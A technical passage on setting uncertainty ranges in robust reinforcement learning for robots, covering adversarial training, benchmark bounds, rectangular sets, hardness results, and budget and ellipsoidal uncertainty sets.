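*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* used a version of this test that needs fewer resources. Its adversaries added commands to the agent's motor commands, at up to a quarter of the agent's full strength. The experimenters repeated the training with different random seeds, then swapped the adversaries between runs, with 20 trials for each pairing. Agents trained against one adversary scored well against their own but very badly against any other, even though all the adversaries had the same bounds. Agents trained against three adversaries at once still scored well after the swaps.

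The three adversaries might have been weaker than the single one, so the experimenters also tested the policies over a range of masses and frictions. On the hopper, the average return was 1,182 for policies trained with no adversary, 1,094 with one and 2,039 with three. Training against one adversary therefore gave no protection over that range. The remedy was a more varied set of adversaries within the same bounds, whereas widening the single adversary's bounds would not have addressed the cause.

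The test is still in use. Wu and colleagues froze each trained agent and trained an adversary against it on four simulated tasks, with five random seeds. On the walking task, their method averaged 300 (standard deviation 47), against 258 (standard deviation 50) for the original method of Pinto and colleagues. On the hopping task, their method averaged 190 with a standard deviation of 191, so five seeds were too few to support a firm conclusion. They did not attack the agent trained without an adversary, which would have shown how much protection the adversarial training gave.

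The same procedure can test the force limit. The designer trains fresh adversaries at, say, 80%, 100%, 120% and 150% of the limit used in training, and looks for the point where the return collapses. If that point is just above 100% and stronger pushes are plausible in the target environment, the limit is too low.

### Impossible, or not yet learned

When an agent fails at one end of a parameter's range, the task may be impossible there, or the agent may not have learned enough. The designer can help distinguish these cases by training a new agent, a specialist, only at that setting. If the specialist succeeds, the setting is feasible and should stay in the set, provided it can occur in the target environment. The general agent may need more training, a larger network or more practice on hard cases.

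If the specialist fails, the setting may still be feasible but hard to learn from scratch. To check, the designer can train for longer, or start the specialist from the general agent's policy and make the environment harder in small steps. Sometimes a calculation can show that a setting is impossible. For example, no policy can keep a robot standing still on a 10-degree ramp if the friction coefficient is below the tangent of 10 degrees, about 0.18. A range that combines such ramps with a friction coefficient of 0.1 therefore contains impossible cases.

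The bicycle robot shows how a specialist can succeed for a misleading reason. Jenelten and colleagues reconstructed the upper 419 meters of their trail in simulation and trained a specialist on it. It finished 89% of 1,000 runs at an average of 9.8 m/s. When they rewarded speed less, it averaged 5.6 m/s and finished every run. Their general policy, trained on 46 km of generated trails, couldn't get through the same simulated section because it hit slalom poles too narrow to show up in its map of the ground.

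The trail was therefore feasible, but the general policy could not detect the poles, so more training on generated trails would probably not have helped it. The poles were in the same places in every run, so the specialist could learn where to steer. A fairer test would move the poles a little between runs. If the specialist then failed too, the problem would be the sensors, and the designer would have to improve the map or remove the poles from the uncertainty set.

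### Finding parameters that don't matter

To test whether randomizing a parameter has any effect, the designer fixes it at its nominal value, retrains, and compares the new agent with the original in a sweep and on the real robot. Jenelten and colleagues found that randomizing actuator gains brought no clear benefit, but they give no figures.

*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* reports a more systematic test, with more than 10,000 trials on real robot arms. The experimenters started with no randomization and added one factor at a time. On a task where the robot rings a bell, real-world success was 2.7% without randomization, 3.1% with random distracting objects, 12.3% with random lighting and 36.9% with random table height. Across all five tasks, distractors alone never added more than about three percentage points. (These policies learned by imitating demonstrations,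 so the ranking may differ for reinforcement learning.)

Randomizing one factor alone can give a different answer about whether it matters than removing it from a full set. For example, lighting may not matter while a robot misses the bell because the table is too high, but may start to matter once the robot can reach the bell. A designer who wants to shorten an existing list of ranges should therefore remove factors from the full set. Removals that are harmless individually may also do damage together. The bicycle robot, for example, could do without randomized gains but still needed some randomization.

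A null result can also come from a range that is too narrow to have an effect, or from too few tests. Jenelten and colleagues widened their ranges slightly before the last of four days of trail tests. The distance the robot covered before falling did not differ significantly between that day and the previous test day, but the two days together had only 45 runs, split between two sections of trail. A team needs about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an 80% and a 90% success rate at the usual 5% significance level. Few teams can run that many on hardware, so "no clear benefit" often means that the test was too small to detect a moderate one.

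### What a benchmark score says about bounds

RRLS, a 2024 benchmark by Zouitine and colleagues, provides ready-made uncertainty sets for six simulated tasks. Each task has sets with one or two varying parameters, and all but the inverted pendulum also have a set with three. The table gives the largest box set for every task except HalfCheetah, whose ranges appeared earlier.

| Task | Varying parameters | Ranges | Nominal values |
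|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | masses of torso, front left leg, front right leg | 0.1–3.0, 0.01–3.0, 0.01–3.0 | 0.33, 0.04, 0.06 |
| Hopper | friction, torso mass, thigh mass | 0.1–3.0, 0.1–3.0, 0.1–4.0 | 1.00, 3.53, 3.93 |
| Humanoid Stand Up | masses of torso, right foot, left thigh | 0.1–16.0, 0.1–5.0, 0.1–8.0 | 8.32, 1.77, 4.53 |
| Inverted Pendulum | pole mass, cart mass | 1.0–31.0, 1.0–11.0 | 4.90, 9.42 |
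| Walker | friction, torso mass, thigh mass | 0.1–4.0, 0.1–5.0, 0.1–6.0 | 0.7, 3.53, 3.93 |

RRLS also has sets of forces, which let an adversary push chosen body parts with a force between −3 and 3 in each direction.

To score a policy, RRLS divides each range into evenly spaced values and builds an environment for every combination. Ten values for each of three parameters would make 1,000 environments. Zouitine and colleagues ran each policy five times in every environment, took the lowest score as its worst-case return, and averaged over ten training runs. This test would miss a failure that occurs only between the tested values.

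The RRLS ranges follow those in earlier papers on robust training, and some would be odd choices for a real robot. One of the ant's front legs can weigh 75 times its nominal mass. The hopper's nominal torso mass of 3.53 is above the upper bound of 3.0, so an agent trained on this set never trains on the nominal hopper. Because the benchmark trains and tests agents on the same set, such choices don't count against an agent's score. This allows a fair comparison of training methods, but it provides no evidence about whether the bounds suit any target environment, so a high score on RRLS is no reason to copy its ranges.

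Scores measured on different uncertainty sets can rank the same methods in opposite orders. Zouitine and colleagues compared agents trained against pushes with agents trained against corrupted actions. When each was tested against its own adversary, the agents trained against corrupted actions scored higher on four of five robots. When both were tested on the same grid of masses and frictions, the agents trained against pushes had the better worst-case score on all five. Zouitine and colleagues warn against treating the first comparison as a ranking, because the two adversaries had different uncertainty sets.

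Testing the bounds requires training agents on different ranges and scoring them all in the same test environments. For the delivery robot, the designer could measure floor friction at thirty places in the buildings where it will work, train agents on friction ranges of 0.3 to 1.0, 0.4 to 1.0 and 0.5 to 1.0, and score each agent on all thirty measured friction values.

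## Why hand-set ranges fail as parameters multiply

The delivery robot's record has three ranges, and one person can fill it in and check it. In 2022, Lanier, McAleer and colleagues argued in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* that setting ranges by hand may stop working as environments get more complicated. Their first example is a cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, which is pushed with unknown strength. The designer sets only the strongest push the adversary may use, and can find it by raising the limit until training fails and then lowering it. But they wrote that hand tuning "may no longer be viable" when the adversary controls many coefficients, the layout of a level or a series of events.

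Lanier and colleagues did not test this prediction in their experiments. On their simulated robots, the adversary set only two numbers, which fixed the distribution of the pushes. They still needed 847 training runs per robot to find out which settings were feasible, because they trained specialists on an 11-by-11 grid with seven random seeds for each setting. With ten parameters, 11 values for each and the same number of seeds, the grid would take about 180 billion runs.

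Several different things go wrong as the ranges multiply, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

### Coverage

Suppose the designer sets each range so that it contains the parameter's true value with probability 0.95, and the errors are independent. With 30 ranges, the probability that all of them contain the true value is

```
0.95^30  =  0.21
```

To get back to 95% overall, each of the 30 ranges must contain the true value with probability 0.95^(1/30), or about 99.8%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, every range has to be about 60% wider. The designer also has to know how often the true value falls outside the wider range, which should be about once in 600 cases, and few teams have taken that many measurements.

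The calculation overstates the problem when errors are correlated. If one badly calibrated scale was used to measure all the masses, the masses are probably all wrong or all right, and the probability that all 30 ranges contain their true values is between 21% and 95%. A miss may also be harmless. On average, 1.5 of the 30 true values lie outside their ranges, but in the delivery robot's sweep, friction just above the upper bound made no difference. The 21% is the probability that the worst-case guarantee applies to the real environment, and the robot may well work without that guarantee.

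### Corners

A corner of a box set is an environment in which every parameter is at one end of its range. Suppose that each of 30 parameters changes the robot's return by between −1 and 1, that the effects add up, and that every value in between is equally likely. The total then has a standard deviation of √(30/3), or about 3.2. With all 30 parameters at their worst, the total is −30, which is 9.5 standard deviations from the mean. With two parameters it is −2, only 2.4 standard deviations out. For n parameters the distance is

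```
n / √(n/3)  =  √(3n)  standard deviations
```

With two parameters, one random draw in eight gets at least halfway to the worst corner, but with 30, fewer than one in a million does. An adversary allowed to set all 30 goes straight to that corner, which it finds easily in this additive case because it can push each parameter separately.

Now suppose the robot can still do its job as long as it loses no more than 6.3. It then copes with about 98% of random draws. To keep the worst corner within the same limit, the designer has to narrow every range from ±1 to ±0.21, which leaves out 79% of the values each parameter can take. So the designer can have ranges that cover the real environment or a worst case that the robot can survive, but not both. (A single limit on the total deviation, as in a budget or an ellipsoid, avoids this conflict.)

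In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) objected to uncertainty sets in which the parameters of each state vary independently. Planning with such a set means preparing for all the parameters to take their worst values at once, "an event that rarely happens in practice".

### Search

A designer who considers five candidate widths for each of ten ranges has 5^10, or about 9.8 million, combinations to choose from. Training a four-legged robot on flat ground now takes roughly four minutes on one graphics processor. At that rate, trying every combination would take 74 years, not counting tests on hardware.

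Designers usually change one range at a time instead of trying every combination. With ten ranges and five widths for each, this takes 41 runs, one for the starting point and four for each range. It works if the best width for one range doesn't depend on the others. But a robot may cope with a 4 kg payload, or with motors at 70% of their strength, and fail when it has both. A designer who tested each range separately would widen both, and the resulting set would include a case that the robot can't handle. Testing every pair of ranges at all five widths takes at most 1,125 runs, or about three days, but can still miss a failure that occurs only when three parameters change together. An exhaustive search is necessary only if many ranges interact at once.

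Interactions between parameters also make it harder to guess which settings are difficult. In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) varied eight parameters of a small robot arm: the gain and maximum torque of each of its four joints. They found that they could no longer tell by intuition which settings were difficult.

One study suggested that the amount of training needed grows exponentially with the number of randomized parameters. If each extra parameter doubled the training, a thousandfold speedup in simulation would allow only about ten more parameters in the same time.

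### The two corridors

Some interactions between parameters make a box set wrong whatever the widths of its ranges. In this invented example, two corridors, A and B, lead from a warehouse's loading bay to its shelves. The warehouse's only pallet truck sometimes blocks one of them, so either corridor may be blocked, but never both. The designer sets one range per corridor, and the table lists the choices.

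| Range for A | Range for B | A blocked | B blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | left out | left out | left out |
| open or blocked | open | included | left out | left out |
| open | open or blocked | left out | included | left out |
| open or blocked | open or blocked | included | included | included |

The designer wants a set that includes the two single blockages but not the double one. No row contains such a set, because any box that includes both single blockages also includes their combination.

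Suppose a delivery earns 100, or 80 if the robot has to turn back and use the other corridor. A robot that finds no way through runs down its battery and gets −20, and one that stays in the loading bay gets 0. A robot that tries A and then B has a worst-case return of 80 over the three layouts that can occur, but −20 over the full box, so worst-case training over the box teaches the robot to stay in the loading bay. If the designer avoids this by fixing B as open, the best policy is to take B every time, which fails whenever the truck is in B.

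If one truck can block at most one of ten corridors, there are 11 possible layouts, but a box that lets each corridor be open or blocked independently contains 1,024. Lanier and colleagues worried about a similar case, in which an adversary keeps traffic in a critical warehouse hallway for the whole run. Physical coefficients can interact in the same way. For example, a steep ramp and a slippery floor may each be manageable alone but not together.

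### Why theorists use rectangular sets

Much of the theory of robust reinforcement learning relies on a similar assumption of independence, rectangularity, which lets nature (the adversary) choose separately for each state and action. An algorithm can then compute the worst-case return one state at a time:

```
v(s)  =  max over a  of  min over P in U(s,a)  of  [ r(s,a) + γ × average of v(s') under P ]
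```

Here v(s) is the worst-case return from state s onward under the best policy, r(s,a) is the immediate reward, and U(s,a) is the set of transition probabilities allowed for action a in state s. The algorithm starts with any guess for v, computes the right-hand side for every state, and uses the result as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9, 44 rounds remove at least 99% of the error.

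Rectangularity matters because the minimum at each state is a small problem of its own. When the set is rectangular, the separate answers fit together into one environment that the set really contains. Grand-Clément describes the adversary as facing an ordinary decision problem in which its "actions" are the transition probabilities it may pick in each state. Standard planning algorithms can therefore find the worst case for any given policy. (A weaker version, s-rectangularity, requires independence only between states, so nature's choices for different actions in one state may be linked. The method still works, but the best policy may have to randomize.)

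The drawback of a rectangular set is that it can make the robust policy too pessimistic. For example, a drone might fly at 15 m/s to a site 3 km away and back, in a steady wind of up to 5 m/s along the route. A headwind on the way out is a tailwind on the way back, so the slowest round trip takes 450 seconds, with 300 against the wind and 150 with it. A rectangular set lets the wind differ from state to state, so its worst case is a headwind in both directions, and the trip takes 600 seconds. If the battery lasts 500 seconds, the robust policy is to stay on the ground, although the drone could complete the trip in every wind that can occur.

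A designer can't avoid this by writing down the correct set and running the same algorithm on it. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, proved that when rewards are uncertain, the algorithm returns the answer for the smallest s-rectangular set containing the correct one. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) reports the same for uncertain transitions and adds that the resulting policy may do badly on new data. For the drone, the algorithm would replace the steady wind with one that changes between the outward and return legs. Schott and colleagues note that when the adversary can perturb each state and action independently, the task often becomes too hard or impossible.

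More realistic kinds of sets don't work as well with this algorithm. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows that rectangular sets are the only ones for which state-by-state computation gives the right answer for every possible reward function. A set that isn't rectangular may still work for a particular task.

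### How hard the general problem is

Without rectangularity, the robust problem is NP-hard. A fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known, such as finding a route that visits every town exactly once.

*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) gives a short proof that finding the policy with the best worst case can be hard even with only two possible environments. Suppose an agent goes left or right at each of five steps, which have the weights 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. In the first environment, going left incurs a penalty equal to the step's weight and going right incurs none. In the second, the penalties are reversed. The agent's total penalty is the sum of the weights where it goes left in the first environment, and the sum of the rest in the second. To minimize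 the larger total, it has to split the weights as evenly as possible. The best split here is 8 + 7 against 6 + 5 + 4, for a worst-case penalty of 15. The obvious shortcut of taking the weights in order and adding each to the lighter pile gives 17. With 50 steps there are over a quadrillion ways to split the weights, and no known method is fast for every list of weights.

The proof assumes that the agent doesn't randomize its actions or use memory. An agent with memory could identify its environment after the first step, so its worst-case cost would be only 8. But the memory such an agent needs can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Li also shows that randomizing doesn't remove the difficulty in general. Training can get stuck at a policy that no small change improves, even though a better one exists, and finding the best randomized policy is NP-hard when the number of environments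 can grow.

For richer sets, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard. In Grand-Clément's proof, the agent earns a reward in only one state, and the adversary tries to keep it away for as long as possible. The longest possible detour visits every other state once before returning. Finding the worst case would therefore also show whether such a round trip exists, which is itself NP-hard to decide.

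Some natural simplifications don't make the problem tractable. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the general problem is strongly NP-hard even for convex sets, meaning that it stays hard even when all the numbers involved are small. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), the problem can be NP-hard even with rectangular transitions if the costs are also uncertain and linked across states, and finding a nearly optimal policy can be just as hard. Mannor and colleagues considered sets in which only a limited number of states may deviate from the nominal model. Their problem is NP-hard if nature fixes the deviations in advance, but tractable if nature decides during the run and the agent sees each deviation after it happens.

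These results are about the hardest cases, and a particular robot's problem may be much easier. With only two physical parameters, a designer can evaluate a policy on a fine grid and be fairly sure of finding its worst case, even without rectangularity. With 30 parameters, the corners alone number over a billion, and the worst case may not be at a corner, so the designer can no longer be sure that the adversary has found the worst environment. The search also takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues, who developed the ADARL method, point out that robust training has to repeat it at every update, which becomes impractical as the numbers of states and actions grow.

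### If only a few parameters matter

One reply to the argument of Lanier and colleagues is that a long list of parameters may contain only a few important ones. The robot that rings a bell gained far more from random table heights than from random distracting objects, and the only cart-pole controller that worked on the real machine had just three randomized parameters. If three of 30 parameters matter, the numbers become manageable:

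| Ranges that matter | All contain the true value, at 95% each | Distance of the worst corner | Combinations of five widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 3.0 standard deviations | 125 |
| 10 | 60% | 5.5 standard deviations | 9.8 million |
| 30 | 21% | 9.5 standard deviations | 9 × 10^20 |

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, developed a theoretical version of this idea. In their model, the transition probabilities for every state and action are a known mixture of a few shared factors, each a probability distribution over next states. The adversary changes the factors, so transitions in different states change together. If the factors vary independently, an efficient algorithm finds the best robust policy. In two numerical examples, that policy performed better than one trained on an s-rectangular set, both on the nominal model and in the worst case. The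 independence assumption is restrictive, because two factors that can't both be at their worst would bring back the corridor problem.

The reply holds best for physical coefficients in average-case training. Even there, the designer has to find out which parameters matter, and tests on hardware often need hundreds of runs to detect a moderate effect. The reply is weaker against an adversary. Suppose three parameters have effects of up to 1 and the other 27 have effects of up to 0.1. In random draws the three dominate, and the designer can safely drop the rest. But an adversary can set all 30 to their worst values at once, and the 27 small effects then add up to 2.7, nearly as much as the 3 from the large ones. For layouts, the list of parameters is even harder to shorten, because any one of a hundred shelves might block an aisle.

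### Writing the interactions down

The warehouse designer could also add a rule that at most one corridor is blocked, or replace the two corridor parameters with one for the truck's position (A, B or elsewhere). Either change gives exactly the right set. Isaac Lab's adjustment that keeps dynamic friction at or below static friction is a rule of this kind, and working robots have been trained with it.

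Rules work well when a designer knows how the parameters interact and can state it briefly. But 30 parameters form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and a designer has to think of each interaction before writing a rule for it. Lanier and colleagues expected that writing rules for which variations are too difficult might become impractical in complex simulations.

How hard this is depends on the task. For a layout that stays fixed during a run, a standard path-finding program can check whether an open route to the shelves exists, so one general rule replaces a long list. No comparably simple program can decide whether some policy could keep a load balanced through a given series of pushes. The designer would have to train a specialist and see. (The method that Lanier and colleagues propose, FARR, automates this by penalizing the adversary when a specialist can't reach a stated return.)

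Rules also complicate training. If a simulator draws ten corridors at random, each open or blocked with equal probability, and discards every layout with more than one blockage, it keeps only 11 in 1,024, or about one in 93. Drawing the truck's position directly is better. A set whose rules link states is also generally not rectangular, so the state-by-state algorithm would ignore those links and return an overly pessimistic answer.

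### If the agent trains for the average

Average-case training almost never samples the corners. This probably helps explain how Baik and Lee could randomize a kitchen robot with a table of 41 lines and still get it to work. If all 41 parameters had additive effects, the worst corner would be 11 standard deviations from the mean, and no training run would come near it. For long lists of physical coefficients, the rarity of corners is the best answer to the 2022 argument, although it doesn't solve the coverage and search problems.

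Hand-set ranges work less well for layouts, where impossible cases can make up much of the set. Suppose a delivery route passes ten places where the robot can choose between two corridors, and the designer draws each corridor as open or blocked with equal probability. Both corridors at a given place are blocked a quarter of the time, so the robot can get through only 0.75^10, or 6%, of the layouts. If each corridor is blocked with probability 0.1 instead, the robot can get through 90% of them, even though the ranges are the same.

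Lanier and colleagues saw average-case training fail in this way in a grid world where only the position of a hidden goal varied. The agent stood on a small platform surrounded by lava. It lost 1 point per step until it found the goal, for up to 20 steps, and stepping into the lava carried a 15-point penalty and ended the run. Most of the possible goal positions were in the lava, so the agent could not reach them without incurring the penalty. The agent trained by domain randomization learned to step into the lava at once, as did the one trained for the worst case.

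Averaging over the range can also give an agent too little practice on cases that are hard but possible. Mehta and colleagues trained an agent on a simulated lunar lander with engine strength drawn uniformly between 8 and 20, and it failed to learn to land with weak engines. An agent trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did well across the whole range. A quarter of the uniform draws had fallen between 8 and 11, but this was not enough. If ten parameters each had a hard quarter, a uniform draw would put all ten in their hard quarters about once in a million runs.

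## Replacing separate ranges with one overall budget

A box over 30 parameters lets the adversary set all of them to their worst values at once, which almost never happens if their errors are independent. One remedy is to keep all 30 parameters but limit their total deviation. The idea comes from robust optimization, which looks for decisions that remain acceptable when the numbers behind them are uncertain. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2001) raises the concern that such decisions might be too conservative and proposes a way to adjust how conservative they are.

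### Budget sets and ellipsoids

The parameters first need a common scale. For each one, the designer divides the deviation from the nominal value by the half-width of the range:

```
z_i  =  (θ_i − nominal value of θ_i) / half-width of range i
```

In a box set, each z_i can take any value from −1 to 1. The budget set of Bertsimas and Sim keeps those limits and adds one more:

```
|z_1| + |z_2| + … + |z_n|  ≤  Γ
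```

At Γ = 0 the set contains only the nominal environment. At Γ = 1 the adversary can move one parameter to the end of its range, or two parameters halfway each. At Γ = n the set is the whole box. Bertsimas (2011) describes such a "budget of uncertainty" as a way for the designer to choose between robustness and performance.

A budget solves the problem of the warehouse corridors and the single pallet truck. If z is 0 for an open corridor and 1 for a blocked one, a budget of Γ = 1 allows either corridor to be blocked but not both. With ten corridors, the same budget allows exactly the 11 layouts that can occur.

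An ellipsoidal set limits the sum of the squares instead:

```
z_1² + z_2² + … + z_n²  ≤  ρ²
```

The designer can also tilt an ellipsoid to fit parameters whose errors are correlated. For example, if two parts of a robot were weighed on the same scale, the measured masses are probably both too high or both too low. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, an ellipsoid with ρ = 2.45, measured in standard deviations, includes the case where both masses are too high by two standard deviations but excludes the case where one is too high and the other too low by that amount. A plain budget set includes either both cases or neither.

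### How large the budget should be

Suppose that the parameters' effects on the agent's loss add up, and that the deviations are independent and symmetric around zero. The probability that the loss exceeds the worst loss in the budget set is then at most exp(−Γ²/2n). For 30 parameters and a probability of 5%, this gives

```
exp(−Γ² / 60)  =  0.05,   so   Γ  =  √(60 × log 20)  =  13.4
```

If each parameter can cost the agent up to 1, the agent has to withstand a loss of 13.4 instead of 30. The saving depends on the number of parameters:

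| Parameters | Γ for a 5% bound | Share of the box's worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2, more than the box allows | 100% |
| 10 | 7.7 | 77% |
| 30 | 13.4 | 45% |
| 100 | 24.5 | 24% |

With fewer than six parameters, the bound gives no reason to use anything smaller than the box.

For an ellipsoid combined with a box, Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet cite a similar bound, exp(−ρ²/2), which doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Setting it to 5% gives ρ = 2.45. With 30 equal effects, the worst loss is ρ√30, again 13.4. With three effects of 1 and 27 effects of 0.1, the worst loss is 5.7 over the box, 4.0 over the budget set and 3.9 over the ellipsoid and box together. Many small effects therefore add much less to the worst loss over either of the last two sets than over the box alone.

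These bounds are cautious because they have to hold for every symmetric distribution, even one that always puts each parameter at one end of its range. In that case, the probability that the loss exceeds 13.4 is about 0.8%. If the parameters are uniformly distributed, it is roughly one in 100,000, and Γ = 5.2 is enough to keep the probability of a larger loss to 5%. The robot described earlier can tolerate a loss of up to 6.3, so it withstands every environment in the set with Γ = 5.2 without the designer narrowing any ranges, but it fails in some environments in the set with Γ = 13.4. A designer who knows something about the distributions can simulate the losses and choose a smaller budget than the formula gives.

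The 5% refers to the loss, and says nothing about whether the set contains the real environment. With 30 uniform parameters, the total deviation averages 15, so about 84% of environments lie outside the set with Γ = 13.4. As Bertsimas and colleagues point out, a bound on the chance of violating a constraint can be much tighter than a bound on the chance that the parameters fall outside the set. The reason is that in a sum, helpful deviations offset harmful ones. (The budget is therefore a limit for adversaries. A designer who used it to filter random draws would throw away five out of six.)

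A robot's return is rarely a sum of separate effects, so the bound is only a guide for returns. For example, a robot that falls whenever the total deviation exceeds 14, regardless of the signs of the individual deviations, would pass a worst-case test at Γ = 13.4 but fall in about 74% of random environments.

The bound also depends on the parameters being independent. Cold weather can weaken a robot's battery, stiffen its joints and ice the floor at the same time, so a budget that excludes this combination leaves out a real case. The designer could make temperature a parameter and let the other three depend on it.

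### Weights taken from the value function

Rescaling treats all parameters alike, even if some hardly affect the return. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, studied the corresponding problem for balls of transition probabilities, seeking the highest return that a policy can guarantee with a given confidence. They proved that the robust policy's guarantee falls short of the best possible one by at most the set's span divided by 1 − γ. The span is the largest difference in expected value between two members of the set at any state and action, so a set with a large volume can still have a small span.

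In the paper's example, an action leads to one of three states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. Shifting probability between the first two doesn't change the agent's expected reward, so the set can be long in that direction. Only the probability of the third state needs a tight limit.

A weighted norm produces such a shape. It multiplies the change in each state's probability by a weight before adding the changes, so a high weight means a tight limit. In *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019) derived a formula that makes each weight proportional to the distance between the state's value and a central value. In the earlier example of four next states worth 10, 20, 30 and 40, the midpoint is 25 and the distances are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the weights are 0.67, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.67, whereas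 equal weights are all 0.5. For a small radius ψ, the adversary can lower the expected value by 30ψ with equal weights but only 22.4ψ with the new ones.

The new shape may no longer contain the true probabilities with the same confidence, so the designer has to recalculate the radius from data. Russel and colleagues did this with 100 simulated samples for each state and action. The table shows the returns they could guarantee with 95% confidence using sets fitted with Bayesian statistics.

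| Task | Equal weights | Weights from the value function |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, swimming against a current | 2,278 | 21,591 |
| Controlling a growing population | −107,348 | −7,552 |
| Managing an inventory | 295 | 419 |
| Cart-pole | 23.9 | 26.4 |

The gains in the guarantee range from about 10% to almost tenfold, but the comparison doesn't include the returns the policies actually earned. The formula also needs a rough estimate of the value function before the set is built, although the robust value function depends on the set.

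### Uncertainty Set Regularizer

Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, shaped their sets in the opposite way, allowing more variation where it harms performance more. Behzadian and Russel's groups had data about the true probabilities and wanted the best guarantee they could get from it. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the true uncertainty set is unknown, and wanted to train the agent against the changes to which it is most sensitive.

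Their method, Uncertainty Set Regularizer, builds a new set at every training step:

1. Take a state and an action, and sample the next state from the nominal model.
2. Estimate the value of that next state.
3. Calculate how fast this value changes with each parameter.
4. Scale these rates so that their squares add up to 1.
5. Use the results as the relative half-widths of an ellipsoid around the nominal parameters.

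The algorithm then subtracts an estimate of the worst loss within the ellipsoid from the value the agent is learning. The agent trains only in the nominal environment, without simulated variations.

In the paper's illustration, a particle at the point (4, 3) moves straight toward a target at the origin, so its action is (−0.8, −0.6). Two friction parameters, both nominally 1, multiply its horizontal and vertical movement. The value changes at rates of 0.8 and 0.6, so the ellipse is a third wider for horizontal friction than for vertical friction. The shape depends on the particle's position. At (5, 0), the particle moves only horizontally, so the ellipse shrinks to a line that allows no change in vertical friction.

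For the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues used a learning algorithm that has no model of friction or mass, so they put the ellipsoid around the predicted next state. This meant the designer didn't need a list of physical parameters. They tested the agents on six simulated tasks, varying four physical parameters one at a time. Of six methods, theirs had the best average rank on four tasks, tied for best on one and came second on the other. On four-legged walking with varied friction, it raised the score from 684 to 970 out of 1,000. But on a task where a two-legged robot had to stand up, it lowered the score from 607 to 515 when joint damping varied.

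The test in which all four parameters changed together is more relevant to an overall budget. In that test, the method improved scores on three tasks by only 2%, 5% and 2% over training without it. On a real four-legged robot, an agent trained with the method could stand, which the ordinary agent could not, but domain randomization was better for walking.

Zhang and colleagues set the size of the ellipsoid by a familiar rule, increasing it until the return in the nominal environment dropped. The sizes differed by a factor of 50 between tasks.

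### The largest noise that a policy can tolerate

Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, express the budget as a loss of return. They ask how much error in its observations a trained policy can tolerate before it loses more than a stated amount, β. Researchers usually give every observation the same error limit, and a test on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, shows why this is a poor fit. A policy that scored 3,548 without errors got these returns when a constant error affected one observation:

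| Observation | Error of 0.2 | Error of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Torso angle | 3,576 | 3,584 |
| Torso height | 2,169 | 1,094 |
| Vertical speed | 3,035 | 995 |
| Torso angular velocity | 3,396 | 415 |

An error of 0.4 in the angular velocity almost destroys the policy's performance, while the same error in the angle has no effect. The most sensitive observation also changes with the size of the error, from height at 0.2 to angular velocity at 0.4.

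Chen and colleagues call their method PD-NUUS, for Performance-Degradation Non-Uniform Uncertainty Set. It gives each observation i its own limit r_i(s), which also depends on the state s. In its ideal form, the problem is

```
maximize     the average of r_1(s) + … + r_m(s) over the states that the policy visits
subject to   J(π) − J(π with errors)  ≤  β   for all errors within the limits
```

J is the discounted return. The limits form a box in each state, but a single β restricts them all together.

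This condition can't be solved directly because errors in the observations change which states the policy visits. Chen and colleagues therefore replace it with an approximate condition, called a surrogate constraint, that measures the losses in the states the policy visits without errors. To allow for the change in states, the constraint adds a penalty of α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's actions with and without errors. A larger α generally means tighter limits.

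They then approximate the loss for small errors by a quadratic function, and replace it with a simpler upper bound that has a separate term for each observation. This gives a closed form:

```
r_i(s)  =  (κ − |g_i(s)|) / M_i(s)
```

Here g_i(s) is the rate at which the policy's actions get worse as the error in observation i grows from zero, and M_i(s) describes how sharply the loss curves upward. The number κ is the same for all observations and states, and the program calculates it from sample runs so that the limits use up the whole tolerance β.

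For example, with a single state, two observations, zero slopes, curvatures of 1 and 16, γ = 0.99 and β = 20, the formula gives limits of 0.61 and 0.04. The observation with 16 times the curvature has a sixteenth of the other's limit. Doubling both limits would require four times the tolerance.

### How well β controls the loss

Chen and colleagues tested policies from four training methods on three simulated robots, with β set to 5, 10, 20 and 40. They ran four kinds of attack on each policy and recorded the largest loss. On HalfCheetah, with the same limit of 0.15 for every observation, one policy lost 10 points of discounted return and another lost 321. With PD-NUUS and β = 20, the four policies lost between 4 and 20 points.

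Across all 48 combinations, the loss stayed within β in 77% of cases and within 1.25β in 85%. Some misses were large, with three policies losing between 106 and 128 at β = 40. The true worst-case losses may be higher.

The results also depend heavily on α, which Chen and colleagues calibrate separately for each policy and robot, using runs without attacks. Their values range from 0.0075 to 0.25. For one Hopper policy with β = 40, raising α from 0.15 to 0.2 reduced the loss from 189 to 22. For another, the chosen α of 0.0075 led to a loss of 128, while 0.02 would have led to a loss of 18. The meaning of β therefore depends on α, which the designer also has to set correctly.

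A theorem in the paper bounds how far the loss can exceed β, but the bound is too loose to help with this. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.15, it is over three million even if no action is more than 1 point better or worse than the policy's average. The policies' discounted returns were between 256 and 422.

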